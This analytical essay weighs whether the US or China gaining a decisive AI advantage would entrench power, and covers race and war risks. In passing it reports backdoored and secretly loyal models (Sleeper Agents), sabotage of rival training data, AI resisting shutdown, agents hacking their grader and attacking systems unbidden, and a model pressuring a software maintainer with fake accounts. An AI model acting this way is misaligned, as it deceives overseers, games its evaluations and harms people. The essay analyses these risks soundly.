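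A government may not need a decisive advantage to become entrenched at home. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that several powers with strong AI might be unable to defeat one another but able to repress their own people, like the rival states in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. His worry seems justified, because the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without advanced AI, despite heavy sanctions and a famine in the 1990s.

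Keeping the United States and China equal would therefore not protect people in either country from their own government. With a decisive advantage, an entrenched government could also extend its control to everyone else.

### Whether AI could keep a government's goals fixed

Even a government that nobody can remove may change as its leaders die or reconsider. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to prevent such changes too. It claims that institutions run by AI could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper says little about how likely this is to happen.

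No government has come close to lasting a million years. A government with a 1% chance of ending each year would last a century on average and have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of ending of about 1 in 1.4 million.

The argument begins with the claim that AI could preserve an institution's goals. A written constitution leaves later generations to guess what its founders would have thought about new problems. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer such questions directly, and the institution could keep copies of it worldwide. If each copy independently had a 1% chance of becoming corrupted, a majority vote among nine copies would go wrong only about one time in 80 million.

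Next, AI systems would do all the work the institution needed to survive, so it would never depend on people who might change sides. If the systems' goals drifted as they learned, the institution could reset them regularly, have fresh copies check the experienced ones, and test them in simulated emergencies. It could even ban lines of thought that seemed likely to change their goals, which might mean ending progress in philosophy.

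Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could run enough loyal AI systems to stop anyone from building a rival force.

Finnveden and colleagues also examine why past governments did not last. The evidence they cite suggests that leaders' deaths mattered more for changing a government's ideology than for ending a leader's rule. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age.

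The argument makes three large assumptions: that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, that its developers can make it reliably loyal, and that one institution already dominates the world. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that such an institution could store its goals and defend itself, but less confident that it could keep its AI systems loyal. The third assumption amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, so the paper can't be evidence that anyone will gain one.

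Voting among copies corrects random damage, but not a mistake in the original training, because every copy would share it. A very centralised system might also have a flaw that lets one cyberattack disable it everywhere. Cybersecurity is the paper's main uncertainty about how much control such an institution would need.

Leaders might not want to fix their goals permanently, since they would lose the chance to change their minds. Finnveden and colleagues reply that leaders would not have to decide all at once. A government might secure itself for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and grow more confident in its values along the way.

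In an earlier Cold Takes essay, *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more careful, but it is still about systems that nobody has built. Its claims about millions of years are too speculative to guide policy towards the United States or China. But a much smaller effect would matter a great deal. A government with an even chance of lasting another 50 years has about a 1.4% risk of ending each year. If AI cut that risk to 0.3%, the government's chance of lasting 50 years would rise to 86%, and most adults living under it would never see it end.

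### A party that fears its own tools

China's Communist Party has held power for 77 years, longer than the Soviet party did. No election or court can remove it, and the army belongs to the Party, not the state. China therefore has fewer checks on its government for AI to remove than a democracy does.

Public protest can still influence the Chinese government. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against the "zero-Covid" lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of the policy. The spread of the virus and a weak economy also pushed it to change course, but a government with nothing to fear from protests would have had less reason to respond to them.

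The Party's leaders have their own reasons to be wary of an automated security force. Mao Zedong died in September 1976, and less than a month later his successor, Hua Guofeng, had Mao's widow and three of her allies arrested. Hua could do this because the commander of the leaders' bodyguards supported him. Whoever controlled an AI security force would have similar influence over the next succession, and far more power.

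Xi Jinping seems to distrust his own generals. The Party expelled He Weidong, one of the army's two most senior officers, in October 2025 and put the other, Zhang Youxia, under investigation three months later. Machines that can't conspire might appeal to such a leader. But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that rulers who use AI become dependent on the systems and the companies that provide them. Xi would still have to trust whoever trained and updated the machines. Rulers often divide their forces so that no single commander can seize power, but this would give little protection if the army, police and bodyguards all used the same model.

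The Party also worries about AI that nobody controls, and in April 2025 Xi called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". 80,000 Hours suggests that fear of misaligned AI could make power-seekers less willing to rely on it. That fear might slow the Party down, but it would fade if the systems began to seem trustworthy.

Entrenching Xi would also differ from entrenching the Party. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping was able to reverse many of Mao's policies because the new leaders controlled the army and the government. If AI systems kept following Xi's instructions after his death, his successors could not reverse his policies in this way. Senior officials who hope to rule one day therefore have a selfish reason to oppose AI systems that follow only one man's instructions.

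### How a few people could seize power in a democracy

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to him. This might begin innocently, because armed forces need a chain of command and the American president already heads one. The danger would come from training military AI to follow the president's orders even when they were illegal.

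The leader of an AI project could instead make its systems secretly loyal to him. The systems would pass the government's tests, be deployed in the armed forces and later help him take power. They might also pass this loyalty on to the models they helped build.

Experiments suggest that AI models can have hidden behaviour that is hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a later Anthropic experiment, four teams looked for a hidden objective that the researchers had given a model. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A government that buys AI without seeing how the company trained it would be in much the same position as the fourth team.

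The third route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the best systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy until they were strong enough to take over. They would not have to tamper with the AI's loyalties if it would help them anyway. Companies already keep some powerful models from the public, often for good reasons, so outsiders may not notice if a model is withheld to help insiders seize power.

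None of this has happened, but in July 2025 users found a small, apparently unintended example of a model deferring to one man. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said it had not intended this and changed the model's instructions.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a consolidation of power by those who already hold it as probably more plausible than a sudden coup. Djuve and colleagues found that changes guided by incumbents were among the most common ways regimes ended. An elected president who already commands the army and chooses its suppliers would need to seize much less power than a coup plotter would.

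### Who would hold a "national" advantage

If the United States or China gained a decisive AI advantage, particular people would give the AI systems their orders. Who held the advantage would depend on who could direct the systems without anyone else's consent, who could retrain them, and who could switch them off. If several independent bodies bound by law shared these powers, the state would hold the advantage. It could also belong to a ruling party, one leader or a company.

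In China the Party would probably take control of any system that seemed decisive. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised Chinese financial regulators. Days later they stopped his company Ant Group from holding what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. A Chinese AI executive could not expect to keep a decisive system from the government for long. It is harder to predict whether the Party's leaders would share control or leave it to Xi.

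Control is more divided in the United States. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could give orders to the copies of Claude it already had, while the company trained each new version. This division limits both sides to some extent. It would disappear if the government took over the company, or if the company's systems became so important that officials could not refuse its terms.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the actors he fears, just behind undemocratic countries with large data centres. He admits that it is "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He thinks companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but could use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of customers. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said that power had become concentrated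 in a few company leaders "almost overnight, almost by accident". These remarks don't help his own industry, which makes them more believable than his warnings about China, but they don't show that Anthropic would restrain itself.

Employees have been one of the strongest checks on AI companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The company could not run without its employees, so they could also have used their power against him. As AI does more of the work, employees will lose that power, much as soldiers would in an automated army.

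### Whether democratic institutions would survive

There is good evidence that democracies resist attempts to seize power. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and Djuve and colleagues found that full democracies break down less often than regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. In Poland, voters removed the Law and Justice party from power in 2023 after it spent eight years weakening the courts and turning state television into its mouthpiece.

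On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Legislators climbed fences to get in, and 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out of the building, which he had not done. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

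South Korea's institutions worked partly because soldiers hesitated. If Yoon had sent machines that obeyed only him, the legislators might never have reached the chamber. Every case in the good record of democracies involved human soldiers and officials, so that record is weaker evidence about a future with automated forces than it seems.

Democratic governments also serve their citizens because they need tax revenue. 80,000 Hours argues that healthy and contented people work better and pay more tax, and that governments would lose this incentive if AI companies supplied most of their revenue. Some oil-rich monarchies already depend little on taxing their people, and their rulers face few demands for a vote. Elections would still give politicians a reason to please voters, but a leader who wanted to abolish elections would risk less revenue by doing so.

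Separate institutions also protect a democracy only if they are separate in practice. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing power over computing is useful only if no single group can block every way of regaining control. Suppose Congress could cut off the money for a president's AI systems, a court could order a data centre to shut them down, and the army could switch to another supplier. If the payments, the data centre's controls and the second supplier all relied on one company's model, whoever controlled that model could defeat all three safeguards.

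## Whether the fears are stated by unequal standards

Most people who warn about one country's AI advantage live in the other country or sympathise with it. Critics say they judge the government they fear by its capabilities and worst conduct, and the one they favour by its stated intentions and best institutions. Judging this way can make either country look dangerous and the other safe.

Both governments judge the other by its capabilities and themselves by their intentions. In December 2025, the Pentagon told Congress that China has a "large and growing arsenal" able to threaten Americans directly, The Washington Times reported. But in the preface to the same report, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Pentagon asks readers to judge the United States by its "peaceful intentions" and says, "We do not seek to strangle,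 dominate, or humiliate China." The American nuclear arsenal is more than eight times the size of China's, and Chinese generals would not base their plans on that assurance. In *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon*, published in China Daily, Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao (2025) complained that the Pentagon "speaks with two voices".

Beijing had drawn the same contrast between the two countries a month earlier. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", and cites American weapons, alliances and missile deployments as evidence. It attributes China's own policy to a "cultural tradition of harmony" and to socialism, and claims that a stronger Chinese military "always adds strength to the world's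 peaceful forces". It also argues that openness about intentions matters most at present, a position that suits China's government because it doesn't publish how many warheads it has.

Anthropic's *2028* has a similar imbalance. Anthropic judges the Chinese Communist Party mainly by its surveillance, hacking and military plans, but describes an "overwhelming AI advantage" for the United States as "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Some American writers are more critical of their own country. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) harshly criticizes China's system but concedes that American AI may be eroding American values, for example through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation.

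### Exchanging the names

The reversal test is a simple way to look for a double standard. The tester takes a claim about one country, swaps the countries' names, and checks whether the evidence still supports it. The rest of the claim must stay the same, and the tester must look equally hard for evidence about both countries.

If the evidence supports a claim equally for both countries, the claim gives no reason to prefer either. If it supports the claim for only one, there should be a reason for the difference that people on the other side could check. Someone who accepts the claim about one country and rejects it about the other without such a reason is relying on loyalty.

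### Anthropic's claims about the Party

Anthropic writes that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor, repress dissidents, hack governments and companies around the world, and strengthen its army. Whether this applies an unequal standard depends on the claim.

The claim about the army is true of both countries. American forces used Claude in Venezuela and Iran, and the Pentagon has cleared Elon Musk's Grok for classified work, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*.

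The claim about hacking probably applies to both countries too, though there is less public evidence of American hacking with AI. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026) records a journalist's question in March 2026 about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to search China's power grids for flaws it could exploit in a conflict. A person familiar with the Pentagon's position had called this a response to China. If the reports are right, the plan resembles what American agencies accuse the Chinese group Volt Typhoon of doing. One difference is that American officials say they don't steal trade secrets to help American companies, while US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers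 with that kind of theft in 2014. But Anthropic's sentence is about hacking in general, not just the theft of trade secrets.

The two countries do differ on censorship. Chinese law requires every public chatbot to uphold "core socialist values". The nearest American equivalent is a July 2025 order that federal agencies buy only "ideologically neutral" language models. It doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public, so an American company can still sell a chatbot that insults the president.

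The claim about dissidents is partly true of the United States, where the State Department reportedly used AI to look for foreign students to deport over their political views. A federal judge ruled against the wider deportation policy. China imprisons its own citizens for criticising the government, and its courts do not stop it.

One critic has rewritten Anthropic's sentence with the White House as its subject. The critic kept the claims about hacking and the army, but replaced those about censorship and dissidents with the accusation that the White House uses AI to help breach international law and fight illegal wars. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only China misuses AI, but it doesn't simply swap the countries, because the accusations changed too. The part about wars would fit China badly, since China hasn't fought a major war since 1979. The original sentence is mostly about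 what a government does to its own people and the new one is mostly about what a government does to foreigners, so a Uyghur and an Iranian could accept both and still fear different governments.

Anthropic also warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos Preview first, the Party would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure. Chinese officials have roughly the same fear about Washington. Anthropic's warning has some basis in law, because Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. Jeffrey Ding grants the claim "some validity" in ChinAI, but cites a study that found the rules unclear about who must report and doubted that the ministry could handle so many reports. No American law is as strict. But Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses in internet cryptography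 long before they told the public, so a government can get early access to such information without such a law.

Amodei's claims about safety are weaker. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that Chinese projects will run risks of losing control that American companies "are carefully preventing". But in the same essay, Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may be more careful than Chinese ones, but they are clearly not preventing these risks altogether.

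The evidence about misuse is better. Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model and repeat that part of the test, so a Chinese reader who distrusts the agency can check the DeepSeek result.

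### The claim that China is purely defensive

A People's Daily editor wrote in Global Times that China is "clearly a defensive power" and that decades of development prove it "beyond doubt". He contrasts China with the United States, which he says favours pre-emptive strikes. The same claim could be made about the United States, and the Pentagon's statements about its peaceful intentions would support it. Official promises can't settle the question, because the same standard has to apply to both governments' promises.

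The record of wars is better evidence for the editor, because the United States has fought several major wars since China's last one. China has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States refuses to do. Outsiders can't verify such a promise, but for decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, as a country might if it only meant to retaliate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks China may now keep a few warheads mounted on missiles.

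Taiwan is the clearest evidence against him. Erickson reported that China's December 2025 exercise around the island included exclusion zones for live-fire drills. If the United States claimed Greenland and held live-fire drills around it, Chinese state media would not call the drills defensive.

China's nuclear build-up is also hard to reconcile with the official description. The State Council's white paper promises to keep the arsenal at the minimum level that national security requires. The Stockholm institute estimates that the arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 600 in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) says the white paper gives only a limited glimpse of the reasons. China may have good reasons, such as fear of American missile defences. But China's State Council Information Office treats American military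 expansion as a sign of hegemonic ambitions, so it can't expect others to treat China's as harmless.

Two of the editor's other arguments also fail when the countries are swapped. He writes that national policy, not technology, decides whether countries go to war, so China's AI is no threat. On that reasoning, an American lead in AI would be no threat either. He also thinks American worries about AI in warfare reveal America's own aggressive intentions. But China's spy chief has publicly worried about American cyber models, and the editor is unlikely to accept that this reveals a Chinese plan for a cyberattack.

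Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, stated a more even-handed standard in March 2026. After criticising the American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, he said that China opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance", according to the ministry's WeChat account. He was talking about the United States, but the principle applies to any country, so others could hold China to it if China took the lead.

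The table sorts some of these claims by result.

| Claim | With the names exchanged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Party uses AI to strengthen its army | True of the US government | Applies equally |
| The Party uses AI to censor speech | Mostly false of the US government | Differs, and anyone can compare the laws |
| China has not fought a major war since 1979 | False of the United States | Differs, and the wars are public knowledge |
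| An overwhelming American AI advantage would deter aggression | Anthropic fears a Chinese advantage | Rests on loyalty unless American institutions would restrain its use |
| A stronger Chinese military always helps peace | Beijing rejects this about American forces | Rests on loyalty |

### Reasons the two countries might really differ

American institutions are the usual reason for treating the two countries differently, and the institutional differences are easy to check. American voters have changed the party in the White House in four of the last five presidential elections. China's legislature voted 2,952 to 0 in 2023 to give Xi Jinping a third term as president. In 2017 China's chief justice, Zhou Qiang, told judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 50 journalists in Chinese prisons in December 2024, more than in any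 other country. Chinese officials mostly defend their system as better suited to China, and don't claim it has independent courts or competitive national elections.

Alliances are harder to interpret. The United States has promised to help defend about fifty countries, while China has one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. Americans see their alliances as evidence that other countries trust the United States and can restrain it. Chinese officials see the same alliances as preparation for a confrontation. Both views can be right, since Japan can object to American plans, and American bases in Japan bring weapons closer to China.

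The United States has used force abroad far more often than China in recent decades, but China has been far more repressive at home. Amodei ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression, but not by their wars abroad. He says the United States has the best AI, so he puts China first largely because of its autocracy and surveillance. That is reasonable if the main danger is totalitarian rule. Someone more worried about foreign attack, as a person in Caracas might be, could want the use of force abroad added as a criterion.

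If one state gained a decisive advantage, its alliances would do little to restrain it, and its good record would do nothing. Elections, courts and the press could still protect its own citizens, as long as they could constrain the people who command its AI, but they would protect foreigners much less. Americans therefore have more reason than Kenyans to be reassured by American institutions.

### Only two futures

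Unequal standards can also affect which futures a writer considers. In the first of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, the United States is far ahead, and the leading AI systems make it harder for autocrats to violate people's rights. In the second, China is nearly level, and Anthropic expects authoritarian governments to shape the rules and automate repression.

Ding compares this choice to the false dichotomies of religious fanatics. He shares the worry about surveillance but sees "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. He also doubts that AI systems will be entirely American or entirely Chinese, since the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

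The two scenarios combine the question of how far ahead the United States is with the question of how each government behaves. Anthropic leaves out the case that critics of an American advantage fear, in which the United States is far ahead and abuses its power. It also leaves out the case in which China is nearly level and fairly restrained. Anthropic does call the scenarios hypothetical and says the competition has no finish line, but it recommends extending the American lead without estimating how likely the missing cases are.

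Other writers describe futures that fit neither scenario:

- Amodei's September plan ends with democracies trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.
- Drexel thinks neither country is likely to break away, because Chinese laboratories follow American ones within months. He expects contests over the values built into AI products, and perhaps shared controls like those that rivals developed for nuclear weapons.
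- Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, expects several winners, with the United States chasing the most powerful AI while China spreads cheap, good-enough AI through its factories and abroad.
- Rendall and colleagues warn that if superintelligence escapes human control, it "might itself become the hierarch", so neither country would dominate.

One reader objected that Ding doesn't take very fast AI progress seriously. This is a fair criticism, especially since Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Fast progress would make a runaway lead more likely and some of the other futures less likely. But we still wouldn't know how the leader would behave, so Anthropic would still have to consider the possibility that an American leader would abuse its power.

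The Chinese white paper also reduces humanity's options to two, "win-win cooperation and zero-sum game", and places China on the side of cooperation. But China could cooperate on arms control and still attack Taiwan.

### False equivalence and the best case for a large difference

People who notice a double standard sometimes overcorrect and treat the two governments as equally bad, often by using one word for very different things. American and Chinese chatbots both refuse to answer some questions, but an American model may refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, while a Chinese one may refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only the Chinese company is hiding history because its government requires it. Both governments also use AI surveillance, but only China's has used it to help put a million or more people in camps.

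Amodei makes the strongest case that the dangers differ greatly. He thinks the Party has "hands down the clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarianism, and that such totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. The Party already has the surveillance system, and the Chinese people have no say in what the Party does. An American leader who wanted the same power would first have to get past Congress, the courts, the states and the voters.

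This argument can hold even if American leaders are no better people than China's, because the danger also depends on whether institutions would stop them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that leaders in both countries have a 30% chance of trying to use AI to rule without limits. If China's institutions would fail to stop them 90% of the time and America's 20% of the time, the risk is 27% in China and 6% in the United States.

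The gap could narrow if AI weakened American institutions. Amodei compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system that might turn on the body it protects, and admits that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. If AI made American institutions fail 60% of the time, the American risk would rise to 18%. The calculation covers only how governments treat their own people. An Iranian would want to know how likely each government is to use force abroad, and on the recent record the United States looks worse.

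### Why a double standard does not make a fear false

The reversal test can expose a bad argument, but a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. During the Cold War, Soviet officials answered criticism of their labour camps by pointing to lynchings in the American South. Those officials had a double standard, as did Americans who condemned the camps and ignored the lynchings, but both the camps and the lynchings were real.

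People can remove a double standard by fearing one country less or the other more, and the test doesn't show which is right. If Anthropic judged both governments by the same rules, it could keep everything it wrote about Xinjiang and add a chapter on American power.

Bias does matter when the evidence is someone's opinion. Anthropic would benefit from tighter chip controls whether or not China was dangerous, so its opinion that China is dangerous counts for less. The same goes for Chinese state media's opinion of the United States. But the leaked police documents from Xinjiang are just as damning whether or not Anthropic mentions the region, and American forces did bomb Caracas, whatever Beijing's reasons for mentioning it.

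## The dangers of pursuing the advantage

The United States and China could do great harm by competing for a decisive advantage, even if neither gained one. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the country that starts the race may lose it, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI.

The danger of losing falls mainly on the United States, because China, according to Rendall and colleagues, shows little public sign of racing to superintelligence. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell fairly advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But if American talk of dominance persuaded Beijing to start a crash programme, the United States would have helped create the rival it feared.

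### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman adopt these assumptions without defending them, and ask what else would follow.

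They think war would become more likely. If an American project could end China's ability to retaliate, Beijing would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the Americans finished. China might not attack if it didn't understand the danger, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. China might also hold back if it didn't know how far the project had got, but secrecy is unlikely to work because other countries can observe huge data centres and their electricity use. And if China held back because it expected to win, the race would be too close for the Americans to spend time on safety.

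If China can steal the project's results through espionage, the United States won't get far ahead, but if China can't, it has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also think the assumptions make loss of control more likely. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, because other countries could keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. That leap would give developers the least time to learn how to control the new system. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, and a hurried, secret project would give the public no say in how they used that power.

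Some supporters of racing accept all this but think the race is unavoidable. They see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats it this way. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. The table gives their illustrative values for one country's choices.

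| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better as long as p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

This result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2. If that value were 9, a country would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival wouldn't race before holding back itself. If it were 12, racing would always be better, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects the United States to avoid war, keep control of its AI and remain a democracy might well choose 12. The two sides therefore disagree more about what would happen to a country that raced alone than about game theory.

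The argument works well against people who want a decisive advantage and ignore the dangers of seeking one. Katzke and Futerman accept that it doesn't apply to people who want only an ordinary lead. It also doesn't show that a country should stop while its rival is racing, since in their own table a country in that position gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back.

In another of their examples, an American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which the government considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would build superintelligence unless it could get the risk from China below 10%, for instance through an agreement it could verify.

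### When attacking looks better than waiting

A country might attack a rival's AI project early because its chance of winning a war would fall once the project was finished. Suppose everything at stake between the two countries is worth 1, and the threatened country would lose 0.2 through death and destruction whether or not it won. If it has a 0.5 chance of winning now, it expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from fighting. If its chance will fall to 0.05 once the rival finishes, fighting then will be worth 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, and it would do better to concede everything and get 0. The country therefore does better by attacking now than by waiting.

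Nuclear weapons can reverse this result. If retaliation raises the losses to 0.6, attacking now is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the threatened country is better off waiting.

| Losses from war | Attack now | Wait, then fight | Wait, then concede everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.55 | 0 |

The example leaves out any concessions by the stronger country. If the threatened country could count on keeping more than 0.3 after the balance shifted, it would have no reason to attack when the losses were 0.2. But its rival might promise a share and later take it back, which is the commitment problem again.

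It also leaves out doubt about whether the project will work. If it fails, each country might keep half of what is at stake, or 0.5. With losses of 0.2, attacking is then better than waiting only if the threatened country thinks the project has more than a 40% chance of success. An attack might also fail to stop the project, which would make attacking less attractive.

A government that feared for its survival might put a higher value on what was at stake. If that value were 2 and the losses stayed at 0.6, attacking now would be worth 0.4. Nuclear weapons therefore make a preventive attack less likely but not impossible.

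Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, they may not be able to destroy a rival's programme, and they would hesitate to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A government might take that risk again if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

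The risk of a preventive attack depends a lot on what leaders believe about AI. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what pushes states towards such attacks and applies this to AGI. The newsletter Import AI sums up RAND's answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". AI experts who convince leaders that superintelligence is close may help them prepare for it better, but may also make them more willing to attack.

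China would probably notice an American project. IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely and thinks American security is too weak to prevent this. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, and Beijing has less reason to attack while they remain sceptical.

The two countries could also end up in a war that neither planned. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both governments could overestimate their strength. Suppose they are disputing something worth 1, and each thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning all of it in a war but would lose 0.2 in the fighting. Each would then expect 0.6 from war, and no peaceful division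 could give both that much.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of attack to prevent a bid for dominance. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a strategic monopoly, its rivals would disable its AI project, so no country would have much reason to try.

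The rivals would start by spying. They could then secretly corrupt the project's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly attack its power or cooling systems with cyberweapons, and eventually bomb its data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence already exists by default. Countries can't currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, and building them deep underground could take three to five times as long. To keep sabotage from turning into a wider war, they want governments to state in advance how they would respond to a bid for dominance. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

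Researchers at RAND doubt that this would keep the peace. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Each government would watch the other anxiously for signs that this point was near, and could easily start a war by mistake. Mazarr repeats the main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

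Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both to stay ready to strike first.

His objection about credibility is convincing for bombing but less so for secret sabotage, since a single spy could ruin an important training run. But secret sabotage is a poor deterrent, because the victim may think the failure was an accident. It might also delay the project without stopping it. The lack of a clear threshold is a problem for every kind of attack, and inspections would solve it only if both governments agreed on what the inspectors should look for.

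Mazarr would rather have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI, and protect their own by hiding, dispersing and duplicating important facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI systems more resilient. But facilities that could survive sabotage would also help a country seeking dominance. Mazarr worries less about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. If recursive self-improvement were very fast, a country that had fallen behind would find his plan much less reassuring.

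### Losing control of the AI

Developers can lose control of an AI system whose aims differ from the ones they meant to give it. In training they reward what a system does, but they can't reliably see why, so it may behave well in tests and differently afterwards. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a very capable one might resist its developers even if it isn't hostile to them.

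Hendrycks and colleagues think recursive self-improvement would make control especially difficult. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the copies would do a decade of AI research in a year. Safety methods that worked on one generation might fail on the next before anyone had studied it. They call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if a country pursued recursive self-improvement at full speed. Other researchers are less sure. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

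Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that training doesn't reliably keep AI agents within limits. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that during a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and reported that no harm resulted. In August OpenAI published a report on a hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These incidents are weaker evidence about whether people could stop a far more capable system.

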